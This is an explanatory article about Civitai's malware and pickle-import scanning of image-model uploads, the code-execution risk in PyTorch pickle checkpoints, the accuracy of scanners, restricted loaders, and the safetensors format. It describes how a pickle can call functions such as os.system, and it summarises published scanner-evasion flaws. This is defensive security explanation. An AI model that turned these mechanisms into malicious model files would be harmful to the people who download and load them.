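# Civitai's scanning of model files and its move to the safetensors format

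## Civitai and the danger in pickle checkpoints

Civitai is a model hub, a website where people upload and download trained models that generate images. Many of its early files were Python pickles, which can run any code on the computer that opens them. Civitai began scanning uploads for dangerous pickles and steered users towards safetensors, a newer format that stores only data.

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, launched Civitai in November 2022. In a VentureBeat interview reposted by AIPressRoom, he said a friend had introduced him to the image generator Midjourney that August. Its speed and range of styles frustrated him, so he moved on to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download and alter. People were already training their own versions of it, in particular styles or with their own faces, and sharing the files on Reddit and Discord. Maier made a version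 for each member of his family, and thought there should be a place that made the models easier to browse.

The site grew quickly. By November 2023 it had three million registered members, and about 7,000 more were joining each day (*Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M*, 2023). The journalist Sharon Goldman wrote in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai, an AI platform accused of deepfakes* that Civitai had grown from a "passion project" of four people into a company of fifteen with 10 million visitors a month. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analysed 230,000 models and over 40 million images from the site in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*.

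On its Hugging Face profile page, Civitai describes its purpose as helping people share and rate "custom models, textual inversions, and more". The largest files are checkpoints, which hold all of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These are stored as tensors (arrays of numbers), and a Stable Diffusion checkpoint runs to several gigabytes. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on that teaches an existing checkpoint one character or style by storing a compressed correction to some of its weights. For example, a grid of 768 by 768 weights has 589,824 numbers, but a LoRA can describe a change to it with two thin grids, 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, which together hold 12,288 numbers. The image program multiplies the two thin grids and adds the result to the original. An embedding, or textual inversion, is even smaller and consists of a few rows of numbers that give the model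 a new word to use in prompts. In 2022 hobbyists commonly saved all of these files with PyTorch, the Python library that Stable Diffusion runs on, and PyTorch saved them as pickles.

Those hobbyists were unusually exposed. They ran Stable Diffusion, often through a free Python program with a web page as its front end, on home computers that might also hold family photographs, saved passwords and work documents. Trying a new style meant loading a file from someone they knew only by a username. More than a year before Civitai existed, the security firm Trail of Bits warned in *Never a dill moment* (2021) that many people who use models have no background in computer science or security and may not know that a model file can be dangerous. When the firm reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021, they agreed to consider more warnings, but held that users had to check for themselves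 where a model came from and whether to trust it. Hobbyists had little way of doing that for files from anonymous accounts.

### A file made of instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. Machine-learning developers adopted it because it needs no extra software and can save almost any Python object. PyTorch's function for saving models, `torch.save`, uses pickle by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* notes.

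A pickle is a series of steps for building an object, whereas most data formats describe their contents. Python's developers call it "a program for a virtual pickle machine" in the comments to their source code, which Chromium mirrors. The machine has a stack, which is a pile where instructions add and remove items, and a memo, which is a numbered list of items to use again later. It carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The item then on top of the stack is the finished object. Programmers call this rebuilding deserialization, or unpickling.

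Trail of Bits explained that the pickle machine can do a lot of harm even though it cannot loop, test a condition or do arithmetic, because two of its instructions give it access to the rest of Python. GLOBAL fetches a function or class by name, and REDUCE calls it with a set of arguments. A function or class that a pickle names in this way is called a pickle import.

A pickle stores functions only by name, so the computer that loads the file must already have them installed. This limits an attacker very little. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that every copy of Python comes with functions that run text as code. Looking up a named function can also be enough to run code, even if the function is never called, because Python runs a module's code when it imports the module.

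### Loading an ordinary checkpoint

A PyTorch checkpoint is really a ZIP archive. Since version 1.6 of the library, the raw numbers have sat in separate files in a folder named `data`, and a pickle named `data.pkl` holds the steps for turning them back into tensors. *Loading Torch Model Details* follows those steps one instruction at a time for a Llama language model, using a reader written in the Go language that imitates Python's. A Stable Diffusion checkpoint goes through the same sequence. For the Llama model's first tensor it runs as follows:

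1. **Fetch the function.** A GLOBAL instruction names `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, a PyTorch function that assembles tensors. Python finds it in the installed library and places it on the stack.
2. **Push its arguments.** The next instructions pile up what the function needs: the location of the raw numbers (a file with 525,336,576 of them), the position at which to start, and the shape of the tensor, 128,256 rows by 4,096 columns. One argument is an empty dictionary, which takes a small fetch and call of its own, with `collections.OrderedDict` as the import.
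3. **Call it.** A REDUCE instruction takes the arguments, runs the function on them and gets back a tensor.
4. **Keep the result.** The tensor takes the function's place on the stack, next to its name, `tok_embeddings.weight`.

Because the machine has no loops, the pickle repeats the whole sequence for each of the model's 291 tensors. The imports hardly vary. Besides the two above, a checkpoint imports a storage class, which determines how PyTorch reads the raw numbers. The Llama file uses a 16-bit type called bfloat16, while a Stable Diffusion checkpoint in half precision, another 16-bit type, imports `torch.HalfStorage`.

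PyTorch's developers have written a short list of everything a plain file of weights should need to import. In Debian's copy of *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the list consists of the basic tensor and storage types, the family of `_rebuild` functions, a class for model parameters and two kinds of dictionary. An import from outside the list needs an explanation, but it does not prove an attack, since some harmless checkpoints contain extra objects.

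### The same steps with a print call

Suppose now that someone changes the function's name and its arguments, and leaves the sequence alone. The harmless function `print`, which displays a line of text, can stand in for the one that builds tensors:

1. **Fetch the function.** GLOBAL names `print`, and Python places it on the stack.
2. **Push its arguments.** There is only one, the text "Hello World!".
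3. **Call it.** REDUCE runs `print`, and the message appears in the terminal window.
4. **Keep the result.** `print` gives back Python's empty value, `None`, which lands on the stack where the tensor should be.

REDUCE calls whatever function is on the stack, so the machine handles both sequences the same way. The image program will probably stop with an error when it gets `None` instead of a tensor, but only after the message has appeared on the screen.

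Code added to a pickle can also run without causing an error. Trail of Bits added a print call to a pickle that held a short list. When the file was loaded, the message appeared and then the list came back intact. Hugging Face ran the same experiment with a line of text and got the same result. A user who loaded a checkpoint altered in this way could make pictures with it and notice nothing wrong.

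The call runs when the user selects the model and the program loads it, before the program has made any images. Downloading or storing the file does not trigger the call. Because the call runs inside a program that the user started, it has the user's permissions and can read, change or delete any file that the user can.

Security specialists call this arbitrary code execution, meaning that an attacker can run any program on someone else's computer. The `print` function is a mild example, but a pickle can name more powerful functions just as easily. Python's documentation includes a tiny pickle that fetches `os.system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and uses it to display "hello world". Trail of Bits built a demonstration model that, when PyTorch loaded it, listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server.

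### Why Python cannot patch it

An update can't close this hole without removing a feature that pickle depends on. When Python saves an object more complicated than a number or a list, the object's class can use a method named `__reduce__` to supply a function and arguments that will recreate it. Pickle records both, and loading the file calls the function with those arguments. Without such calls, a pickle could hold little beyond numbers, text and simple collections, and PyTorch could not get its tensors back. Python's developers have also promised, in the source comments, that the meaning of an instruction will never change, so that old pickles stay readable.

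Python's maintainers once tried to make loading pickles safer. Up to version 2.2, Python checked for a marker that declared a function or class safe to use in unpickling, though the *Security* notes for that version still advised against loading data of dubious origin. In *new features for 2.3?*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), proposed dropping the marker along with other "pseudo security features". He wrote that loading pickles from an untrusted source was "insane, and nothing can help us there". The checks were removed in version 2.3. Van Rossum and Peters (2003) designed a new version of the pickle format for that release in *PEP 307*. According to the source comments, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safe loading, and no use of pickle justified the work. Python's *pickle* documentation now has a warning near the top: "Only unpickle data you trust."

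A program can partly protect itself. The same documentation shows how to write a loader that refuses every import outside a list of approved names, which blocks the `os.system` example. But in 2021 Trail of Bits found that none of the machine-learning libraries it inspected had done this, and it judged that attackers could almost always get around such protections. Other ways of saving a model offered little protection. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists eight common Python methods, including `torch.save`, that let an attacker's code run when a model is loaded.

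PyTorch has since adopted a restricted loader of its own. From version 2.6, `torch.load` by default runs only the functions needed for plain weights and a few other basic types, and it imports nothing else. This protects users much better than a general-purpose filter, because a file of weights needs so few functions. PyTorch cautions that a hostile file could still crash the program or corrupt its memory. The change came too late to help Civitai's first users, as PyTorch's developers were still discussing in 2022 whether to make safe loading the default.

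### The first scanners

Those users could inspect a file before opening it. Python's `pickletools` module lists a pickle's instructions without running them, so a program can collect the names that follow each GLOBAL and flag the suspicious ones. *picklescan*, an open-source scanner on Python's public package index, PyPI, works this way. It accepts a single file, a folder or a web address, and it can look inside PyTorch's ZIP archives. Its developers demonstrate it on a model named "totally-harmless-model", which the machine-learning YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had put on Hugging Face. The scanner reports that the file imports `eval`, which runs text as code, and counts one infected file and one dangerous import.

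Picklescan runs from a command line, which made it too difficult for many people who only wanted to make pictures. In late 2022, Stable Diffusion users began sharing desktop versions. One developer, diStyApps, built a graphical interface for picklescan and described it as "simple and portable" in the project notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Stable-Diffusion-Pickle-Scanner-GUI* entry. A video tutorial explained what a pickle was and showed viewers how to install two scanners.

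This was a sensible but awkward response, because people had to hear about the danger, install a scanner that was itself a program from a stranger, and remember to run it on every download. A hub could check each file once, when it was uploaded, for everyone who might download it, and Civitai started doing this.

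## How Civitai scans uploads, and what the scans miss

Civitai runs an antivirus scan and an import scan on uploaded model files. It also computes each file's hashes, which are short fingerprints of its contents. The site publishes the results through its API, which lets other programs request its records.

The antivirus scan uses ClamAV, an open-source program that looks for known malware. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents this scan. The import scan, which applies only to pickles, compares a file's imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones without loading the file. Civitai also computes six kinds of hash in a separate step, documented in *ModelHash*.

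A file's record can hold four fields about the scans:

- `virusScanResult` is the outcome of the antivirus scan.
- `pickleScanResult` is the outcome of the import scan.
- `pickleScanMessage` is a short text listing the imports that the scan found.
- `scannedAt` is the date and time of the scan.

### A record from January 2023

Realistic Vision is a Stable Diffusion checkpoint for making pictures that look like photographs. Its creator offered version 1.2 both as a pickle and as a safetensors file, each of about 4.1 gigabytes. A user saved Civitai's API response for that version on Hugging Face, and it contains these scan results:

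| | Pickle copy | Safetensors copy |
|---|---|---|
| File name | `realisticVisionV13_v12.ckpt` | `realisticVisionV13_v12.safetensors` |
| `pickleScanResult` | Success | Success |
| `pickleScanMessage` | Three imports: `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, `collections.OrderedDict`, `torch.HalfStorage` | No Pickle imports |
| `virusScanResult` | Success | Success |
| `scannedAt` (UTC) | 16 January 2023, 04:31 | 15 January 2023, 13:37 |

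The three imports in the pickle copy are the usual ones for a plain Stable Diffusion checkpoint in half precision. Anyone who knew that could tell from the message that this pickle imported nothing unusual.

"Success" therefore means only that the file passed, not that it has no imports, since both copies got the same result. A cautious user in 2023 could learn more from the message than from the result.

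Civitai scanned the safetensors copy ten minutes after the creator made the entry for that version. It scanned the pickle copy about fifteen hours after the entry, but the pickle copy has the higher file number, so the creator probably added it later. The time between its upload and its scan is unknown.

Civitai's documentation from 2026 has a less detailed example. The sample file in Civitai's *Model versions*, a 6.9-gigabyte safetensors checkpoint called WAI-illustrious-SDXL, has "Success" for both scans but no `pickleScanMessage` or `scannedAt`. The sample listing in Civitai's *Models*, which covers the same file, has hashes but no scan results. If live responses match these samples, a program can still learn that a file passed, but not which imports the scan found or when it took place. This matters little for a safetensors file, which has no imports to list, but for an old pickle the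 user loses the most informative part of the record.

### Identifying a file by its hash

People often copy image-model files without keeping a record of where they came from. A checkpoint may come from a friend or an old hard drive, and anyone could have changed its file name. A hash still identifies the file because it depends only on the contents.

The user computes the file's SHA256 hash, a string of 64 characters, with a standard command on their own computer and sends it to Civitai, which returns the record of the matching version, including any scan results. The user doesn't need an account or have to upload the file. A program can look up 100 files in one request, or 10,000 if it needs only the version numbers. Civitai returns an error if it has no matching file or if the version is unpublished.

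Changing a single byte of a file changes its SHA256 hash, so a match shows that the user's copy is identical to the one on Civitai. A copy of a malicious upload would also match, so a match doesn't show that the file is safe. The same version of a model may also come in several files with different hashes, as with the two copies of Realistic Vision.

Civitai also accepts shorter hashes. AutoV2 is the first ten characters of the SHA256 hash, and image programs use it to record which model made a picture. The preview pictures for Realistic Vision contain the model hash `8194f84cdc`, which matches the safetensors copy, so the creator made them with that file. Short hashes are useful as labels but weak as a security check, because an eight-character hash such as AutoV1 has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an attacker to build a harmful file that matches.

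### What remains unclear

Civitai was running both scans by 15 January 2023, about two months after the site opened. The exact start date is not established, and neither is the program Civitai uses to scan pickle files for imports. Civitai names ClamAV as its virus scanner in its developer documentation but does not name a pickle scanner.

It is also unclear whether people can download a file that has failed a scan or is still waiting for one. Civitai explains that a model's files and download link disappear from the record when moderators archive the model or take it down, but it does not say there whether a bad scan result has the same effect.

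Other hubs have different rules. Hugging Face scans files each time someone uploads a change. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan or may have had a failed one, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. Arc en Ciel, another image-model hub, describes a stricter rule in *Trust*, under which it delivers only files with a clean result and blocks those still waiting. If Civitai doesn't block waiting files, the first people to download a new upload may get it before any scan has finished.

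### Why one scan is not enough

ClamAV works well on malware that someone has already caught and described. A malicious pickle may contain no known malware, only the name of an ordinary Python function and a command for it to run. Hugging Face runs ClamAV on every upload, but says it "doesn't cover pickle exploits" and added an import scan for that reason.

Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) measured this gap in *SafePickle*. They collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious pickle-based files from Hugging Face, which they labeled by translating each pickle into ordinary Python code and inspecting it, without running anything. ClamAV caught 3 of the 79 malicious files and wrongly flagged one harmless file. In a second collection, it caught 27% of the malicious files.

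An import scan, by contrast, looks only at pickle instructions, so it would miss an ordinary computer virus uploaded under a model's name. Running both scans checks for more threats, and model hubs are not the only services that do so. *Scanning Files*, from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, explains that the agency's model registry, Bailo, runs both ClamAV and an import scanner called ModelScan by default.

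### How an import scanner decides

Picklescan is a good example of how these scanners work, because its code is public and Hugging Face "relies heavily" on it, according to JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan*. It labels an import innocuous if it is on a list of safe names, dangerous if it is on a list of unsafe names, and suspicious if it is on neither. For example, it labels the tensor-building function in Realistic Vision innocuous and `eval` dangerous. Its PyPI page shows a separate result for failed scans, so a program can tell an unreadable file from a clean one.

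The suspicious imports are the hardest to handle. A hub that lets them through is using a blocklist, which stops only imports already known to be dangerous. Python has a huge number of functions, and every installed library adds more, so a blocklist will always have gaps. A hub that rejects suspicious imports is using an allowlist, which accepts only approved ones. This leaves an attacker far fewer functions to work with, but the hub will also reject harmless models that use unfamiliar functions.

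Hugging Face lets users decide whether to trust a file. It displays the imports beside the file, highlights any that look suspicious and warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof". Its staff maintain the lists used for the check as best they can and do not audit Python packages for safety.

### False alarms

The named-entity model `ner-english-fast`, which picks out names of people and places in English text, had more than a million downloads when Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined it in *PICKLEBALL*. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers went through the file's operations by hand, then read the source code of flair, the library behind the model, to check that those operations belonged there. They concluded that the model was harmless, but few users could check every download this way.

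Many false alarms occur because an import scan shows which functions a pickle names, but not what it uses them for. Python's `getattr`, for instance, fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but Hugging Face's own Transformers library also writes it into the files where it saves training settings. According to Ohayon and colleagues, about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face were harmless.

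Even a fairly good scanner could produce that figure. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. It wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless models, or 6.3%, and caught 75 of the malicious ones. At those rates, if a hub received 10,000 pickles, ten of them malicious, ModelScan would catch about nine of the ten and also flag about 634 harmless files. Almost 99% of its alarms would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

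Measured rates depend heavily on the files in the test. Ohayon and colleagues ran several scanners on their own collection and on almost the same files that Kellas and colleagues had used:

| Scanner | Own collection: harmless files flagged | Own collection: malicious files missed | PickleBall collection: harmless files flagged | PickleBall collection: malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
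| Picklescan | 100% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| ClamAV | under 1% | 96% | 1% | 73% |
| Fickling | 14% | 43% | 43% | 12% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Picklescan flagged every harmless file in one collection and only 7% of those in the other. The first collection probably had many files with imports that scanners flag, so 100% is a poor guide to what a typical user would see. The ModelScan figures are harder to reconcile, because Kellas and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 6.3% on nearly the same files for which Ohayon and colleagues report 100%. The two teams probably ran the tool differently or counted different things as an alarm, and the lower figure is more believable for everyday use.

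Neither team tested files from Civitai. Plain Stable Diffusion checkpoints have only a handful of familiar imports, so they should cause fewer false alarms than the varied models on Hugging Face.

### Missed attacks

A missed attack is worse than a false alarm, because someone may open a file that passed the scan when they would otherwise have avoided it. ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious models in the test by Kellas and colleagues. Five of the nine used functions that ModelScan's developers had not put on its blocklist. Adding those functions would catch the same five files, but not a file that used another unlisted function.

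The same researchers tested ModelTracer, which loads a model and monitors what the model does. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as a sign of an attack.

Picklescan's 3% miss rate is much lower, but most of the malicious files in these collections were not designed to get past it. One that Ohayon and colleagues found on Hugging Face had the same import list as an ordinary model, yet it ran a system command when loaded. In 2025 researchers disclosed several flaws that let malicious files pass picklescan, which its developers fixed. JFrog found three of them, and GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) describes another that also affected ModelScan. Trail of Bits reported in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a malicious pickle it uploaded to a test page on Hugging Face went undetected.

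A scan result from 2023 reflects what the scanner could detect that day. If Civitai has not rescanned an old pickle file, "Success" on its record does not rule out tricks that researchers discovered later.

### Allowlists and restricted loaders

Trail of Bits responded by building an allowlist into Fickling, its tool for analysing pickles. A file passes only if all its imports are on the approved list, so the developers don't have to predict every function an attacker might choose. Fickling's miss rates in the table probably don't measure this approach, since Ohayon and colleagues say the version they tested warns about known dangerous constructs.

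Ohayon and colleagues proposed SafePickle, a scanner that counts how often each kind of instruction occurs in a pickle and ignores the names of imports. A model trained on labelled examples then classifies the pattern as malicious or harmless. On their own collection, the best version caught 87.5% of malicious files and flagged 3% of harmless ones. When they tested it on the PickleBall collection without retraining, it caught 93% but flagged 39% of the harmless files, so its false alarm rate also depends on the files tested.

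Kellas and colleagues moved the check to when a model is loaded. Their program, PickleBall, first analyses the source code of the library that produced the model. It identifies the classes that the library's models contain and the functions Python needs to rebuild them, then turns these into an allowlist for that library. This takes about 14 seconds, once per version of the library.

When the user opens a model, PickleBall replaces anything outside the allowlist with an inactive placeholder. It stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder, so harmless models with unneeded leftovers from training can still load. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, and slowed loading by less than 3% on average.

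PyTorch's restricted loader, which has one fixed allowlist, also stopped all 84, but it loaded only 157 of the harmless models. The 95 it failed to load all came from four libraries, including flair, whose models contain custom objects. It loaded every model from the other twelve libraries. Kellas and colleagues also surveyed 1,426 popular Hugging Face pages that offered only pickles, and found that 15% had at least one model the loader would not load.

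Restricted loading also has weaknesses. Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so an attacker who tampered with the library could get a harmful function onto the allowlist. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might also combine permitted functions into an attack, though they knew of no case of this. PyTorch's simpler loader would usually be enough for the files that most Civitai users open. The three imports in Realistic Vision are all on the loader's allowlist, so it could load that checkpoint normally and still reject a copy with an added call to `os.system`.

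## How safetensors removes the risk, and how Civitai promoted it

Scanners and restricted loaders are meant to separate harmless pickles from harmful ones. Safetensors files hold only numbers and a short description of them, so they don't need this sorting. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022, two months before Civitai opened.

### The layout of a file

The format's specification, in Docs.rs' *safetensors*, divides a file into three parts:

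1. **Header length.** The first 8 bytes hold one whole number, the length of the header in bytes.
2. **Header.** This is text in JSON, a common way of writing named values. It lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends.
3. **Data.** The rest of the file is raw numbers, with one tensor directly after another.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors* guide shows how to save a file with two tensors, a 2×2 grid called `embedding` and a 2×3 grid called `attention`. PyTorch uses 32-bit numbers by default, and each takes 4 bytes. The four numbers in `embedding` need 16 bytes and the six in `attention` need 24, for a total of 40 bytes of data.

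The library's source code, in Docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, sorts tensors by number type and then by name, so `attention` comes first. The header looks like this:

```
{"attention":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"embedding":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[24,40]}}
```

`F32` stands for 32-bit numbers, and the offsets count from the start of the data. The text is 130 bytes long, and the library adds six spaces to reach a multiple of eight. The whole file takes up 184 bytes:

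| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The header length, 136 |
| 8–143 | The header text and six spaces |
| 144–167 | The six numbers in `attention` |
| 168–183 | The four numbers in `embedding` |

### Why there is nothing to execute

To load `attention`, a program finds its entry in the header, reads the first 24 bytes of data and arranges them as a 2×3 grid. A pickle would specify the function that does this, so an attacker can substitute a different one. With safetensors, the function is part of the loading program, and nothing in the file can change it. If an attacker named a tensor `os.system`, the program would treat the name as a label. The header can also include notes about the model, but only as text.

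An attacker could still try to crash the program with a badly formed file, so the library checks the header before it loads any tensors. It rejects any header longer than 100 MB, which stops an attacker from using an enormous header to fill the computer's memory.

The library also checks that each tensor starts where the previous one ended, that its size matches its shape and number type, and that the last tensor ends where the file does. The size of `attention` should be 2 × 3 × 4 bytes, which matches the expected 24. Since tensors cannot overlap, a small file cannot expand into a huge amount of data when a program loads it.

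The library itself could contain a bug that an attacker might exploit, but it is small enough to inspect closely. Its developers put it at about 400 lines of code when they compared it with the 210,000-line library for HDF5, an older data format.

### Why loading is faster

PyTorch's usual loading method makes an extra copy of the numbers in the computer's main memory. Safetensors can avoid this by using the data directly from the file, which is called zero-copy loading. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that this makes loading around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

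Hobbyists with graphics cards gained less, because the numbers still have to be copied to the card. Rentry's *A guide on safetensors and how to convert .ckpt models to .safetensors*, written for Stable Diffusion users, mentions only "a bit faster load times". It also suggests settings for people whose safetensors files load more slowly than their old ones.

Programs can also load one tensor without reading the rest, since the header lists every position. This helps when several graphics cards share a large model. The format's developers cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, on eight cards from ten minutes to 45 seconds. A website can also read the first 8 bytes of a remote file, then fetch just the header. Hugging Face uses this method to display information about models, according to its *Safetensors documentation*.

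### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face wanted an outside audit of safetensors before making it the default in its own software. According to EleutherAI, an AI research group, Hugging Face ordered the audit in close collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. But *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), the audit report, names EleutherAI as the client. Two consultants from Trail of Bits reviewed the code for a week in March 2023.

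The auditors reported ten problems and rated none high in severity. The most notable was that the library accepted files with extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might open it as a harmless safetensors model while another opened it as a different, malicious model. They demonstrated polyglots with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing four samples. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data.

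Two other problems also had a medium rating. A tensor with a carefully chosen shape could make the library miscalculate the tensor's size and crash, and the library had too few tests with hostile files. Hugging Face added the missing checks and more tests.

The auditors also found that a script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded pickles without restriction, so a malicious pickle could run code during the conversion. They left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its site. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message to the script.

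By late April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. It reversed its fix for the remaining one, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch produces models that contain them.

The auditors also recommended replacing the JSON header in a later version, because programs can interpret unusual JSON differently. If a tensor's name appears twice, for example, one program may use the first entry and another the last. The specification now forbids duplicate names, but the format still has a JSON header.

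EleutherAI reported that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is fair for the code that reads safetensors files, but not for the conversion script. A week's review cannot rule out every bug, but it gave users more reason to trust the format than its developers' word alone.

### What Civitai did

Civitai labels each model file as SafeTensor, PickleTensor or Other in its API records. Users can therefore tell the formats apart before downloading, and a program can filter out pickle files.

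Civitai also let users choose which format they preferred. According to its older API documentation, a program could request only the main file of each model, and for a signed-in user, Civitai would choose that file based on their "preferred format options". A user who preferred safetensors could then get that version of a model like Realistic Vision, which came in both formats. Civitai's 2026 documentation for the same option doesn't mention format preferences.

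Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* documents another Civitai tool, which extracts the header from a safetensors file. A program can then read the file's description of its tensors, and any notes from the creator, without loading the model.

These measures made safetensors easier to recognise and choose, but did not ban pickles. Civitai is not known to have made safetensors the default for every user, converted uploads automatically or set a special limit on pickle uploads.

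Model creators and the developers of image programs probably did at least as much as Civitai to spread the format. The Rentry guide first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened, and its author urged people to stop uploading pickles. By March 2023 the author was reporting that most new Stable Diffusion models came as safetensors. In *ImportSafetensors*, Murzin describes the format as very popular on Civitai. It is unclear how many of the site's files are still pickles.

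### Arc en Ciel's stricter rule

Arc en Ciel blocks normal downloads of pickle files. Its policy, set out in *Model Safety & Download Verification*, covers any file ending in .ckpt, .pt or .pth. Even if such a file passes a ClamAV scan and loads safely in PyTorch's restricted loader, it stays blocked until someone reviews it in isolation. Safetensors files also have to pass a structure check before the site delivers them.

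In October 2026, the site counted 16,064 downloadable versions. Of these, 15,976 were safetensors files, none were pickles, and 14 were in ONNX, a format that also stores a model's structure.

Unlike Civitai's labels, this rule protects people even if they don't know what a pickle file is. The same rule would probably cause more disruption on Civitai, which has far more models, many of them from a time when hobbyists commonly shared pickles. Some creators may no longer be around to convert their files, so a block could make their models unavailable.

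### Converting old files

A program normally converts a pickle to safetensors by loading it, taking out the tensors and writing them to a new file. The new file won't contain any malicious code from the pickle, but loading the pickle will already have run that code on the computer doing the conversion.

The Rentry guide warned readers about this and advised them to convert files within their image program, which had a built-in pickle checker, and to scan suspicious files first. But scanners miss some attacks, so it is safer to use a restricted loader or to convert the file on an isolated computer with no passwords or personal files. The auditors recommended restricted loading for Hugging Face's script.

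Hugging Face also offers an online converter for any public model on its site. According to the company's *Diffusers documentation*, the service downloads the pickle, converts it and uploads the result as a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or ignore. The service is an attractive target for attackers because it opens files from strangers and sends out new ones that owners may trust. Casey and colleagues recount that in February 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack it.

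Conversion can also go wrong without an attacker. The same researchers found developers complaining that converted files would not load or that converted models performed worse. The format stores numbers unchanged, so a faulty conversion is a more likely cause than the format. Conversion is more complicated when a model uses the same tensor in two places, because PyTorch and safetensors handle this differently. For ordinary image checkpoints, the Rentry guide's author reported that both formats produced identical pictures.

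### What the format leaves out

Safetensors is safer partly because it stores less. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) note in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that it cannot save a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or callbacks (functions that run at set points during training). PyTorch's format can store both, along with the current training state. Someone using safetensors who wants to pause training and resume it later may therefore need other files as well.

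This matters little to most Civitai users, because their image programs already include the code for Stable Diffusion's architecture and need only the weights. For a model with an unusual architecture, the user has to get the code elsewhere, and that code may be harmful even if the weights are safe.

### How widely developers have adopted it

In August 2024 Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 Hugging Face model pages that predated safetensors but whose owners were still updating them. Of 4,889 updates to model files, 418 added a safetensors file. In about 96% of those cases, the owner had accepted a pull request from the online converter. Almost all the owners also kept the old PyTorch pickle file, so people could still download and open it.

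Across the site, people had used the converter on 35,094 models. Owners had accepted only 13.9% of its pull requests and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Many owners had probably never asked for a conversion, since anyone can request one for a public model. Those who discussed the pull requests mainly wanted to make sure the new file worked. Some developers valued the format's security, but others cared more about speed. One said that faster loading in the Stable Diffusion web interface mattered more than security.

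These figures are weak evidence about newer models because the researchers deliberately chose old pages. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Pickle files were still in use, though, and Kellas and colleagues had found many popular pages that offered only pickles.

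### PyTorch's alternative

The main alternative is to keep the old files and open them with PyTorch's restricted loader, which the `weights_only` setting turns on. Before making this setting the default, PyTorch displayed a warning that loading a file without it could run malicious code, as the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, reported.

Weights-only loading doesn't require anyone to convert files, but its protection depends on the program that opens them. If the program uses an old version of PyTorch or turns the setting off, a malicious pickle can still run its code. A safetensors file has no such code to run, whichever version of PyTorch the user has. Trail of Bits, which develops its own pickle scanner, still advises people to avoid pickles entirely if they can.

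A programmer can also enforce that choice. Hugging Face's Diffusers documentation shows how to replace `torch.load` with a function that only raises an error, so the program cannot open a pickle through it by accident.

In April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while Hugging Face's two main developers on the project still lead the daily work. Existing files work as before. Hugging Face is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models.

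## Attacks on model hubs that a safe weight format does not stop

Safetensors makes the weight file safe to open, but someone who downloads a model also relies on the uploader, the hub, any files that come with the weights, and the program that loads them. The format covers only part of this:

| What the user relies on | What can go wrong | Does safetensors help? |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader | An attacker imitates a known company or developer | No |
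| The hub | An intruder replaces a model's files | Partly: a replaced weight file still can't run code |
| The weight file | It runs code when a program loads it | Yes |
| The weight file | Altered numbers make the model misbehave | No |
| Files beside the weights | A script or a settings file carries the attack | No |
| The loading program | A bug lets a model's files run code | Partly: it makes bugs less likely when reading weights, but not elsewhere |

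### Hugging Face's defences

Hugging Face runs more scanners than Civitai is known to use. Besides ClamAV and its own import scan, it displays results from several outside companies. Code in a model is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner analyses it for signs of malicious use, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. The security company Protect AI contributes Guardian, which also looks for attacks in files from the machine-learning library Keras. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* dates that partnership to October 2024.

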